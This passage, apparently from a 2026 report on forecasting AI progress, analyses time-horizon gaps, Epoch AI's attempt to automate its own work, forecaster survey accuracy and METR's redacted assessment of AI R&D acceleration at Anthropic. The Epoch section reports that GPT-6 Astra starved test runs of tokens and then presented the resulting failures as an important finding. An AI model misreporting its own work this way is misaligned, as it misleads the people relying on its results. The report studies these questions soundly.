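Converting the index to a time horizon adds another error, because the index covers more than software. Lee scores GPT-6 Astra highest in mathematics, at 170, six points above its software score. On the line Ho and colleagues fitted between ability and time horizon, using Astra's software score instead of its overall score would shorten its estimated horizon by about a quarter.

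In an addendum to the post, Naam responds to three objections, including that the index might not be the ideal measure and that Anthropic may simply be far ahead of the other companies. Anthropic's possible lead matters for the ratios of 133 and 177, because the best public model on 1 September was Anthropic's Fable 5, and OpenAI's and Google's internal figures are weak evidence of how well a Claude model would do at their work. It matters less for the ratios of 33 and 41, which pair each company's internal results with its own models. Anthropic could help settle the question by publishing comparable success rates. It does publish the share of its research and development work that Claude leads, but The Rundown AI notes that this measures something different from success on delegated tasks.

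### An expert's hour and a contractor's hour

Much of the remaining gap may come from how people measure human time. METR's testers were new to their tasks, and on some problems its contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as its own staff. OpenAI's researchers mostly give agents work on systems the researchers already know. If OpenAI estimated how long the work would take those researchers, a task it counts as one hour could count as 5 to 18 hours on METR's scale. Dividing Naam's ratio of 33 by those numbers reduces it to about 2 to 7.

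This rough correction comes from a handful of problems, and METR's other tasks may need a smaller one. But it shows how a model could have a six-hour horizon on METR's tasks and a much shorter one at OpenAI without either figure being wrong. A contractor spends much of the six hours learning things an employee already knows, and models read unfamiliar code very quickly.

Other corrections would widen the gap. ErnestScribbler calculated that accounting for humans' failed attempts raises METR's horizons by 28% to 47%, which would raise the ratio from 33 to between 42 and 49. Which tasks researchers delegate probably matters more. They presumably avoid giving agents work that seems hopeless, so success across all of OpenAI's research tasks would be lower than the published rates.

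Naam explains the 33-fold gap by saying that real work is messier than benchmarks, and METR's results on its own messier tasks suggest that this is part of the explanation. METR's method also gives horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for work that requires looking at a screen and operating a computer than for software, so a 33-fold gap between two kinds of work is not shocking. It is still a serious problem for anyone who has used the software chart to predict when companies will be able to replace researchers.

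### Is the gap growing?

If the gap stayed at 33 times, METR's trend would still be a useful guide to everyday work, with a delay. Multiplying a horizon by 33 takes about five doublings, so at METR's latest pace of one doubling every 3.6 months, agents at OpenAI would reach any given horizon about 18 months later than the benchmarks implied. A delay that long could make a forecast for next year badly wrong, but it would make little difference to concerns about the next decade.

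Naam claims that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's internal 80% horizon rose much more slowly between June and October than the benchmark extrapolations did. If so, the delay will keep getting longer, and the forecast is wrong about the growth rate as well as the level.

OpenAI's March and October success rates provide a test of this. The table repeats the earlier calculation for both months. To account for the addendum's remaining objection, about impossible tasks, the last row assumes that 20% of each month's tasks were impossible for any agent, perhaps because the instructions were wrong or the agent lacked access to something. That row gives the task length at which agents would complete 80% of the possible tasks.

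| Measure | March | October | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours | 5 months |
| 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |
| 80% horizon, without impossible tasks | 19 minutes | 44 minutes | 6 months |

The middle row supports Naam. Over seven months, METR's latest trend would multiply horizons by almost four, while OpenAI's 80% horizon rose by less than a third. But the 50% horizon, which requires much less extrapolation, more than doubled. It grew more slowly than METR's latest trend but faster than the seven-month doubling in METR's original study.

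Allowing for impossible tasks changes the result because they limit success regardless of task length. If a fifth of tasks are impossible, agents can't succeed at more than 80% of them, even when the tasks take one minute. Better agents get closer to that limit, but their 80% horizon across all tasks barely rises. METR's tasks are less likely to have this problem, since people completed most of them first. Nobody outside OpenAI knows how many of its delegated tasks were impossible, and 20% is only an illustration. Even after allowing for impossible tasks, a gap of about nine times would remain between 44 minutes and 6.6 hours.

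Naam therefore has a good case that benchmark horizons are much longer than the tasks people can reliably delegate, but a weaker case that improvement at work has fallen far behind improvement on benchmarks. Both of OpenAI's success rates at least nearly doubled in seven months. Changes in delegation could explain some of the increase, but so could better models.

### Useful agents that usually fail

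An 80% horizon is a sensible measure for someone who wants to delegate a task without checking the result. It can be a poor measure of usefulness when people do check. Suppose a task would take a researcher three hours, and an agent has a 46% chance of completing it. If the researcher spends 10 minutes explaining the task and 20 minutes checking the answer, delegating saves an average of 53 minutes, even though the agent fails more than half the time. If the mistakes are subtle and checking takes 90 minutes, delegating wastes an average of 17 minutes.

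OpenAI's researchers seem to find the agents worth using. At list prices, the median researcher used $2,400 of agent time a day in October, and the 90th-percentile researcher used $23,000. In a survey of 101 people, the median respondent said they would give up 40% of the team's headcount for three months of access to frontier agents. The question was hypothetical, and OpenAI doesn't pay list prices for its own models, so neither figure measures how much extra research the agents produce. eWeek reports that experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August, but researchers also had much more compute by then, and nobody has separated the effect of the agents from that of the compute.

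In interviews, OpenAI's staff complained about the agents' poor research judgement and "AI slop". They credited humans with the GPT-6 Astra ideas that the company examined, but said that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had helped produce key pretraining insights for GPT-6.2 Astra. A forecaster who looked only at how often agents finish tasks would miss such contributions, because one good idea can matter more than many completed tasks.

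### Epoch AI tries to automate its own work

Epoch AI avoided the delegation problem by choosing the tasks itself and giving them to several models. In November, Hong (2026) tested six models on real Epoch tasks for *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*. None of the models, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the two with the highest scores on Epoch's own index, met the standard for Epoch's employees.

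*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) had described the design a month earlier. The tasks come from five categories of regular work, including graphic design and planning research projects. A model has to find the relevant background and use tools, as an employee would. Epoch marks the output against a list of requirements that it would also apply to a human, and a score of 100% means Epoch would be happy to automate the task. In that October round, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with an average of 65%.

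Epoch would have rejected or revised every one of those outputs if an employee had submitted it. The models did better on coding and data analysis than on open-ended work, much as METR found with its judgement tasks. They could suggest promising research directions but struggled to turn them into experiments. In one pilot experiment, Astra gave the models it was testing so few tokens that 22% of runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models.

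Anyone who accepted that finding would have drawn the wrong conclusion, and only someone who understands how the experiment should work could catch the mistake. Such checking takes an expert's time, which helps explain why a score of 65% can be worth much less than 65% of an employee's work.

The standard also makes sudden progress more likely. Imagine a task with 20 requirements, each of which a model meets independently with the same probability:

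| Chance of meeting each requirement | Chance of meeting all 20 |
|---|---|
| 65% | 0.02% |
| 95% | 36% |
| 99% | 82% |

Real requirements vary in difficulty and mistakes tend to cluster, so the true numbers would differ. But as in the earlier example of a sum with a ten-digit answer, steady improvement on individual requirements could lead to a sudden jump in completed tasks. A forecaster should therefore track the share of requirements that models meet as well as the number of tasks they pass.

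Epoch's results also need some care because it has changed which tasks it tests. Before the October round, it removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. Removing tasks that models can do keeps the test difficult, but it lowers the average score and makes it more likely that every model will fail every remaining task. If Epoch keeps doing this, its scores could stay near 65% while models take over more of its work. The list of removed tasks would then be better evidence of progress than the scores.

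Epoch researcher Anson Ho had tried something similar in February. The models failed all of Ho's tasks, and Ho forecast that they would no longer fail all of them by the end of the decade.

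## Forecaster surveys of 2024 to 2026: who predicted progress best

Ho's forecast was one person's judgement, whereas surveys collect hundreds of judgements that their organisers can score once the outcomes are known. Since late 2024, three large surveys have collected forecasts on overlapping questions from very different groups of people. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, concluded from two of them that superforecasters and the public had underestimated AI most, that AI experts had also been too slow, and that company leaders had been only slightly too optimistic. The original surveys contain many underestimates, but they give less support to Todd's ranking of the groups.

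### How the surveys asked their questions

The website AI Digest ran its survey from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025. Dean and Lifland (2025), in *AI 2025 Forecasts*, counted 421 respondents. Most questions were about numbers that anyone could check at the end of 2025, such as the best score on a named benchmark. AI Digest recruited mainly through X and its newsletter, and the respondents were unusual. According to Epoch AI, half of them expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030.

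The Forecasting Research Institute runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which regularly surveys AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters, who have excellent records at predicting world events. Because LEAP surveys the same people repeatedly, researchers can distinguish changes of opinion from changes in the sample. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) compares panelists' ratings of AI's likely importance by 2040, on a ten-level scale, with the ratings they gave nine months earlier. The superforecasters' average rose by 0.39 levels, the experts' by 0.20 and the public's by 0.07.

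Some LEAP questions have no clear outcome to check, so the panel's own later opinion settles them. This once caused a serious mistake, which the forum post *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s …* (2025) pointed out. LEAP had asked what percentage of panelists would call AI progress slow, moderate or rapid in 2030, then reported the answers as probabilities. Someone certain that 23% of the panel would choose "rapid" would answer 23%, even if they thought rapid progress had almost no chance of happening. Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* now carries a correction.

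LEAP's headline date for artificial general intelligence (AGI), 2050, is the median expert's date on the condition that most panelists agree before 2100 that AGI exists. The median expert thinks this condition is 80% likely to be met, so the overall probability reaches 50% only when the conditional probability reaches 62.5%. The experts' conditional medians are 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065, which puts that point around 2057.

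AI Impacts, a research project, surveys people who have published at the top AI conferences and journals. Its 2024 survey had 1,580 respondents (*Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*). For each milestone, respondents give three pairs of numbers, each a year and a probability. Analysts then fit a curve to each person's answers and combine the curves, and both steps require judgement (Adamczewski, 2024, *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*). Rewording a question in such surveys can change the answers substantially, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026). Grace, Sandkühler and Stewart warn that expertise in AI research doesn't make someone an expert forecaster.

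### What people got right and wrong about 2025

The AI Digest survey is the easiest of the three to score because its deadline has passed. The last column shows how often respondents' 80% intervals contained the outcome.

| Question about the end of 2025 | Starting value | Median forecast | Outcome | Intervals that held |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research; 1 is a human expert baseline) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 87% |
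| SWE-Bench Verified (software repairs) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% | 87% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 70% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 86% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% | 77% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 58% |
| Americans who call technology the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% | 73% |

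Respondents underestimated scores on Cybench and OSWorld, overestimated them on SWE-Bench Verified, and were almost exactly right on the other two benchmarks. They predicted about half the actual revenue and more than three times the actual public concern.

The median FrontierMath forecast was very accurate, partly by luck. OpenAI announced o3 while the survey was open, and the best score jumped from 2% to 24%. *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* notes that o3 had already beaten the median end-of-2025 forecast among people who answered before the announcement. Epoch AI found that this group's forecasts were about 30 points too low and the later group's about 10 points too high. These errors nearly cancelled out in the combined median, and a different mix of early and late answers would have made it less accurate.

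Some respondents expected developers to avoid publishing high Cybench scores, since these could suggest that a model was good at cyberattacks. They were predicting what companies would disclose as well as what models could do, and they overestimated the companies' reluctance to publish.

Epoch AI attributes the revenue miss mainly to extraordinary growth, but the survey's starting figure was also out of date. It was OpenAI's revenue from August 2024, $4.7 billion, and the companies were earning about $6.4 billion by December. The median forecast implied growth of 3.4 times from the survey's figure, while actual growth from the December figure was 4.75 times. If respondents took the survey's figure as current, the outdated figure made their forecasts too low by a factor of 1.36 and underestimating growth made them too low by another factor of 1.40, so the two errors mattered about equally.

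Respondents also gave probabilities that OpenAI would raise its own ratings of its models' risks. The medians were 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for autonomy and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. All three ratings rose, so the medians' average Brier score was 0.26, slightly worse than answering 50% every time. Three questions are too few to establish much, but the reasoning behind the weapons forecast is instructive. OpenAI would raise that rating if a model either helped experts invent a new threat or helped people with basic training create a known kind. Many respondents argued that inventing new threats would be hard, and gave too little weight to the second, easier route.

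The intervals look better than the medians. On the five benchmarks, they contained the outcome 81% of the time on average, close to the intended 80%. But fewer than half of the respondents gave intervals, and they all forecast the same seven outcomes. If most people extrapolate from the same few scores, they'll be right or wrong together, so these 906 intervals are much weaker evidence of calibration than 906 intervals for separate events would be.

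Forecasters' longer-term expectations about AI made little difference to their accuracy. Those who expected human-level machines by 2030 predicted higher benchmark scores than the others and were slightly less accurate overall, but the difference in accuracy was small enough to be due to chance.

### Todd's comparison

Todd made formal forecasts as a member of LEAP from August 2025. By the October 2026 comparison, actual results had far exceeded two of them.

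| Measure | Todd's forecast | Other forecasts | Result so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, end of 2026 | 32% | Mostly lower | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (competitive programming), end of 2026 | 23% | Lower on average | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| 80% time horizon, end of 2026 | 6 hours | 3 to 3.5 hours | 3.1 hours for Mythos Preview |
| Revenue of leading AI companies, end of 2026 | $225 billion | $90 billion from superforecasters, for OpenAI and Anthropic | $100 billion by July 2026 |

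Todd's fifth forecast was about the share of work tasks people would do with AI's help by the end of 2025. Most forecasters expected 4%, and the result was 5.7%, which was inside Todd's interval. Todd also expected models to reach 97% on FrontierMath in 2030, and they nearly did so four years early.

Scoring in October makes forecasters look more pessimistic than they were. When a quantity keeps rising, an underestimate is clearly wrong as soon as the quantity passes it, while an overestimate may look possible until the deadline. For example, Todd's revenue forecast may well turn out too high, but nobody could count it as a miss in October.

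"Almost everyone" is also too broad. The AI Digest respondents correctly predicted 40% on FrontierMath for the end of 2025, which was higher than Todd's forecast for a year later. They had volunteered for a survey about fast AI progress, so they don't represent forecasters in general, but they show that some people expected much of the 2025 progress.

The ranking of groups depends on the question and the date. Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, LEAP asked what the 80% time horizon would be at the end of the year. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 hours among superforecasters and 3 hours among the public. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR estimated 3 hours 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview, which was already above the public's forecast but still slightly below the other two.

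On that question, the superforecasters predicted slightly faster progress than the experts, the reverse of Todd's order. They expected AI to complete 8-hour tasks with 80% success by 2028, compared with 2030 for the experts and 2037 for the public. An older comparison, *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, scored superforecasters' and subject experts' 2022 answers to 38 questions. The two groups did equally well overall, and both underestimated AI progress.

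The experts' two horizon forecasts also imply very different growth rates. To go from LEAP's starting point of 1.5 hours to 3.4 hours by December, the horizon would have to double about every seven months, but to go from 3.4 hours to 8 hours in 2030, it would have to double only about every two and a half to three years. The experts may have expected a severe slowdown, but people often answer questions about distant years without checking what their answers imply about the near future. The experts would have seen the conflict if they had plotted both answers on one chart.

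Todd's forecast of 6 hours was better, though perhaps still too low. At METR's later doubling time of 3.6 months, a horizon of 3.1 hours in April would become about 17 hours by the end of December. Mythos was ahead of trend, so this estimate may be too high.

### Todd's two mistakes

In early 2025, nobody knew whether progress would continue at the faster rate seen since 2024 or return to the old rate. Todd's forecasts were often halfway between the two, and Todd says this is partly why they were too low when the faster rate continued.

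Splitting the difference can be reasonable. If both trends are equally likely, the midpoint minimizes the expected squared error, even though it will be wrong either way. If progress had slowed, the same forecasts would have looked too optimistic. Still, a separate probability for each trend would have been more useful, as in the earlier example of the company choosing its safeguards.

The other habit was to treat benchmark scores as if they rose in straight lines. Todd now regards a move from 2% to 4% and a move from 10% to 20% as similar steps, because both double the score. If a score starts at 2% and doubles every six months, it will reach 16% after 18 months, while a straight line through the first two results gives 8%. The doubling pattern only works for low scores, since a score can't double from 60%.

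On FrontierMath, however, an S-shaped curve would have predicted 2026 progress little better than a straight line. The best score rose from 24% to 40.7% during 2025. Extending that rise to September 2026 gives 53% on a straight line and 55% on an S-shaped curve, but the actual score was 94%. Measured on the S-curve, models improved roughly five to six times as fast as they had the year before. No choice of curve would have revealed this speed-up from the 2025 scores, and Todd also admits to giving too little weight to further acceleration.

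### Does a run of underestimates justify raising the next forecast?

Forecasters who have been too low several times should find out why, but raising every new forecast by the size of the last error can count the same evidence twice. Suppose a slow trend leads to 20 on some index, a fast trend leads to 60, and a forecaster predicts 40. The result is 60, which is 50% above the forecast, so the forecaster should now put more weight on the fast trend. If that trend gives 100 for next year, adding 50% for the same miss produces 150, which neither trend supports.

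After o3 beat the earlier FrontierMath forecasts, new respondents to the AI Digest survey overcorrected and made forecasts that were too high. Todd reports correcting both habits by the end of 2025 and forecasting more accurately after that, so raising forecasts further to offset the old errors would be hard to justify.

Several misses may also have one cause. FrontierMath, LiveCodeBench Pro and the time horizon all depend partly on the same improvements in reasoning and reinforcement learning. A forecaster who misjudges those improvements will miss all three, so the misses aren't three independent signs of pessimism.

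A correction that works for one kind of question may not work for another. An earlier Open Philanthropy analysis of AI forecasts on the prediction site Metaculus found that forecasters had underestimated benchmarks but overestimated compute, research publications and, to a lesser extent, economic measures. In 2025, forecasters underestimated revenue, but Todd and most others correctly predicted that AI would have little visible effect on GDP and employment by now. A sensible forecaster would move benchmark forecasts closer to the recent trend and assign more probability to very high results, without raising every AI-related forecast.

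### Company leaders

Todd suggests that when AI company leaders say something will happen in six months, we should expect it in six to 18 months. That would make the leaders better guides than many of the surveys, but Todd doesn't list the predictions behind this rule, so readers can't check how often it works.

Forecasters look less accurate in collections of individual predictions. *2025 in AI predictions* grades a sample of public forecasts and finds that those about 2025 mostly overestimated AI. Elon Musk of xAI said AI would "probably be smarter than any single human" in 2025, which the review grades as mostly false. Dario Amodei of Anthropic predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. The review grades this as false "in the relevant sense" on the grounds that the number of lines isn't a good measure, so a reader who disagrees could grade it differently.

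AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had settled five predictions by September and counted only one success, a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Its misses included Altman's prediction that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025. The sample is very small, and the ledger deliberately picks the most prominent predictions. The larger review warns of a similar bias, since people who make striking predictions about next year are more likely to expect striking progress.

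Todd's rule has a selection problem too. We can measure how late a prediction was only after it comes true. Suppose leaders promise five things within six months. If four happen after a year and the fifth never happens, the average delay is six months, calculated from the four successes alone. A fair score has to use a list of predictions compiled before the outcomes are known, and count the failures.

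Companies' forecasts can also be too cautious. The same review quotes OpenAI's forecast that AI would make "very small discoveries" in 2026 and more significant ones in 2028 and beyond. In September 2026, the company published an AI-generated solution to one of the most famous open problems in mathematics. Knowing about unreleased models should help company leaders make forecasts, but the need to raise money and sell products may bias them. A forecaster can use their statements as evidence of what companies are trying to build, and use other sources to estimate when they will succeed.

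### The mathematics miss

The largest error was about when AI would solve a famous open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem. According to Todd, the median answer in the December 2024 researcher survey was about 2054. In 2000, the Clay Mathematics Institute had offered $1 million for a solution to each of the seven Millennium Prize problems. OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to one of them in September 2026, about 28 years earlier than the median forecast. That problem concerns the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. Todd adds that AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems by October.

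The previous year's survey had given a similar answer. VentureBeat's *Survey says there’s a 50% chance AI beats humans at all tasks* reports that researchers in 2023 expected AI to need 27 years, until 2050, to solve a Millennium-type problem and 22 years to prove theorems that leading journals would publish. The expected date for a Millennium-type problem seems to have moved about four years later between the surveys, just as reasoning models were beginning to improve quickly at mathematics.

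A median of 2054 would imply about a 4% chance of a solution by September 2026 if the chance were the same every year. The other forecasts suggest that bad luck alone doesn't explain the researchers' miss. Todd, who expected faster progress than most, gave only a 7% chance of a solution by December 2027.

LEAP's experts came closer. The median expert in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium problem by 2040. If the annual chance is constant, this implies about 13% by the end of 2027. That is nearly twice Todd's figure, though "substantially help" is an easier condition to meet.

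Todd attributes the miss to FrontierMath scores rising much faster than expected, and to having thought there might be a larger gap between solving hard problems with known answers and having new ideas. The second belief was reasonable when models were weaker. A computer can check the answer to a FrontierMath problem, and Epoch AI notes that a model can sometimes guess it from an informal argument, whereas an open problem needs a complete proof and nobody can tell the model which approach will work. Models began solving open problems within months of mastering FrontierMath.

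Some people were close. Todd credits Eric Schmidt, formerly Google's chief executive, who said in July 2025 that world-class AI mathematicians were likely within a year. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of AI forecasts, called this "pure fantasy". Aidan McLau had earlier given a 60% chance that one of OpenAI's o-series models would solve a Millennium problem in 2025. That forecast failed, with a Brier score of 0.36, but it was less than a year early. A scoring rule for fixed deadlines gives no credit for a near miss, so a survey meant to identify who understands the pace of progress should collect probabilities for several dates.

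A conditional question would also have helped, such as how soon AI would solve a famous problem after scoring 90% on FrontierMath. Respondents would then have had to estimate the gap between the benchmark and original mathematics, and readers could have updated the forecast as scores rose.

### Can AI models forecast AI progress?

AI models have recently become very good at ordinary forecasting questions. *AI forecasting in 2026* describes a comparison in which professional forecasters still led the bots by about 20 points in spring 2025. That year de Neufville wrote that even the best language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters on social and political questions. But *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that by July 2026 AI agents were statistically indistinguishable from skilled humans on ForecastBench, the Forecasting Research Institute's benchmark.

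This doesn't establish that AI can predict its own successors. Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions, objects in *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* that the questions resolved so far favour short periods and topics with plenty of data. Forecasts of the next frontier model often cover longer periods and have less data to draw on. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, also lists conditional forecasts among the abilities that researchers still need to test. Someone estimating how much a larger reinforcement-learning run might achieve would want such forecasts.

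The closest evidence comes from science more broadly. *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (Wu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) uses questions built from 4,760 scientific advances between January 2024 and March 2026. It tested six models on advances made after their training data ended. GPT-5.4 correctly picked the method behind an advance from four options 79% of the time. It was right only 49% of the time when predicting whether an advance would happen, while always answering no would have been right 57% of the time.

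All six models also predicted dates that were too late on average, GPT-5.4 by 9.5 months and Claude Sonnet 4.5 by 12.6. The human surveys showed a similar pattern, but the choice of questions may explain part of the models' error. Wu and colleagues asked for dates only for advances that had already happened by March 2026. If a model predicts ten advances for 2027 and two of them arrive early, a test of only those two will show that the model's dates were too late and leave out the other eight.

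Another weakness of testing models on past events is that they may have already seen the answers. Researchers could run a cleaner test by asking several models in January to predict December's benchmark scores, time horizons and release dates, publishing the models' probabilities immediately, and scoring them alongside the human panels on the same questions.

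## METR's assessment of Anthropic: forecasting from evidence the public cannot see

Survey respondents and people who fit lines to benchmark scores have to forecast from public evidence. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, Anthropic showed METR much of the evidence those forecasters lack. METR wanted to find out how much faster Anthropic's models were improving than before, and how much of the difference came from AI doing AI research. It published its answers on 5 November without most of the supporting evidence, which Anthropic had removed.

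### What METR saw and what Anthropic removed

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) says METR's team was equivalent to about two and a half full-time staff. In eleven weeks, the team held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. METR's own description, which Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, also lists measures of pretraining and RL, and forecasts of a future model's results. Outside forecasters usually have to guess at all this information.

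The data also included the date when most employees got access to each model. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) explains that these dates let METR put models that Anthropic never released on the same timeline as the public ones. METR didn't try the unreleased models itself and didn't ask to. Anthropic could decline individual requests, and midway through the assessment it dropped a planned check of how it divided its compute between capabilities and safety.

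METR's *Progress Report* (2026) explains that, before this assessment, METR had access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for its first Frontier Risk Report. It found that agents could complete software projects that would take experts days or weeks, provided that progress was easy to check, but did much worse when the work needed strategic judgement. METR wrote a private report for each company, and the companies then approved which non-public evidence it could publish, according to backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*.

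The terms have varied widely between projects. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) disclosed that Anthropic could have vetoed the whole review, though it removed nothing.

| METR's work in 2026 | Main evidence | The company's power over publication |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier Risk Report | Tests of internal models at four companies, plus non-public information | Could withhold non-public evidence |
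| Review of Anthropic's misalignment section | Anthropic's internal risk report only | Could veto or redact; removed nothing |
| Assessment of acceleration at Anthropic | Internal data and interviews | Could redact non-public information; removed most of the key evidence |

For the acceleration assessment, METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk. It could also disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted material, which they did. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. The missing material includes key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

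Anthropic's reason was that the information "could accelerate other AI developers". In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) had called compute and training information commercially sensitive and presented close access for evaluators as the alternative to publishing it. The company had started giving METR staff access similar to an employee's. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Anthropic gave the six employees workspace and company equipment but could still require some redactions.

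The reason for the redactions is plausible. If Anthropic has found a way to do research twice as fast, a description of the method would be very useful to competitors, and someone worried about a race between AI companies might not want them to have it. But a company that cared only about its profits would redact the same pages, so readers can infer little about Anthropic's motives from the redactions.

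### About twice as fast

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at around twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, though the team was not unanimous. It combined several kinds of evidence, and the evidence it could publish came mostly from Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index.

| Estimate | Speed relative to the earlier rate |
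|---|---|
| Internal index, main analysis | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Internal index, other analysis choices | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| With models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times; 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |

The 95% interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of models or the assumption about how the difficulty of test questions is distributed. Changing that assumption produced the range of 1.1 to 2.9, and Brinsa reports that most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well. A value of 1.1 would mean hardly any acceleration, while 2.9 would mean Anthropic was making almost three years' worth of progress at its old rate every year.

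METR offered two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models, in which case 1.4 would underestimate the real improvement. The public can't tell which explanation is right, and so can't tell whether Anthropic's progress has nearly doubled or risen by less than half.

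Still, the main estimate is close to 1.86, the lowest of the ratios that Anthropic published in April. Seven months and several models later, that ratio had barely changed, although the highest, 4.28, had not lasted.

METR guessed that AI caused most of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80%. If the rate of progress has exactly doubled, an 80% share would mean that other causes raised it to 1.2 times the old rate and AI supplied the rest. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It thought that factors other than AI had probably played a large part in late 2025 and that AI had since become the main cause.

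The interviews suggest how this could happen. One researcher told METR that people used to skip experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that they tried far more with AI. METR did not find that AI could make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without human help, though staff described "signs of life". So the 80% is mostly a claim about human researchers working faster with AI.

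### A jump, a late start or a lasting acceleration

Someone who sees only the public models can still argue that Mythos Preview was a single jump and that progress then returned to its old pace. Mowshowitz thinks the unreleased models rule this out. Anthropic had published an estimated acceleration of about 1.7 in a system card, and adding the unreleased models raised the estimate to METR's 1.9.

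An example shows why the later models matter so much. Suppose the index had been rising by 15 points a year, and the jump four months after October 2025 was 5.8 points, the amount by which Mythos beat Anthropic's old trend. The table gives the total gain since October 2025 under three readings.

| Months since October 2025 | Jump, then the old rate | 1.9 times the old rate throughout | Jump, then 1.63 times the old rate |
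|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10.8 points | 9.5 points | 10.8 points |
| 6 | 13.3 points | 14.3 points | 14.9 points |
| 12 | 20.8 points | 28.5 points | 27.1 points |
| 24 | 35.8 points | 57.0 points | 51.6 points |

In spring 2026, a jump and a lasting acceleration predicted almost the same scores. By October, their predictions differed by nearly eight points, so a few strong unreleased models could rule out a pure jump.

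They do much less to rule out a mixture. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's graph with a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one, and found that this also matched the data well. In the example, the mixture is only 1.4 points below METR's line after a year, which is far too little to detect with scores this noisy. But it implies slower growth from then on, about 24 points a year instead of 28.5. dprkay guesses that progress ran at about 1.5 times the old rate for much of 2026 but had recently reached twice the old rate.

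The timing also makes it harder to argue that AI caused the acceleration. Researchers need time to learn to use a new model well, and the models they build with it take time to train. dprkay guesses that better pretraining methods take three to six months longer to show up than better post-training methods. An acceleration that starts on the day a strong model arrives therefore seems too early for that model to have caused it, though an earlier model, such as Opus 4.5, could have.

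Anthropic may instead have gone through the same acceleration as OpenAI, only later. nostalgebraist argues in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024) that the industry's acceleration in 2024 was really an acceleration at OpenAI, whose reasoning models took over the frontier. Anthropic's models showed no such change until late 2025, when their rate of improvement also roughly doubled. Each company therefore sped up once, and nobody attributed OpenAI's speed-up to coding agents, which weren't good enough in 2024. Anthropic's speed-up could likewise be the result of large-scale RL, which it adopted later.

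This is a strong objection to inferring the cause from the index alone. It also matches METR's view that something other than AI mattered in late 2025. The disagreement is about why the faster pace continued through 2026. The material Anthropic removed includes METR's reasons for crediting AI.

OpenAI's pretraining losses provide some public evidence on this. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham found a break in them in February 2026, even though they left OpenAI's internal model out of their fit. Late adoption of RL can't directly explain why a base model predicts text better, because developers measure pretraining loss before RL begins. So something else was speeding up progress at one leading company in 2026. It could have been AI assistance or bigger training runs, and Anthropic may not have had the same experience.

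Hiring may also be part of the explanation. By dprkay's count, two of the eleven researchers quoted in METR's report mentioned it, and one called it the biggest factor. Another researcher favoured a non-AI factor, but the report redacts what it was.

### From doubled progress to a tenfold gain in labour

Doubling the rate of progress would require much more than making each researcher twice as fast. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) tried to estimate how much more. Cotra works at METR but didn't take part in the assessment or see the unredacted report, so the calculation starts from the published conclusions.

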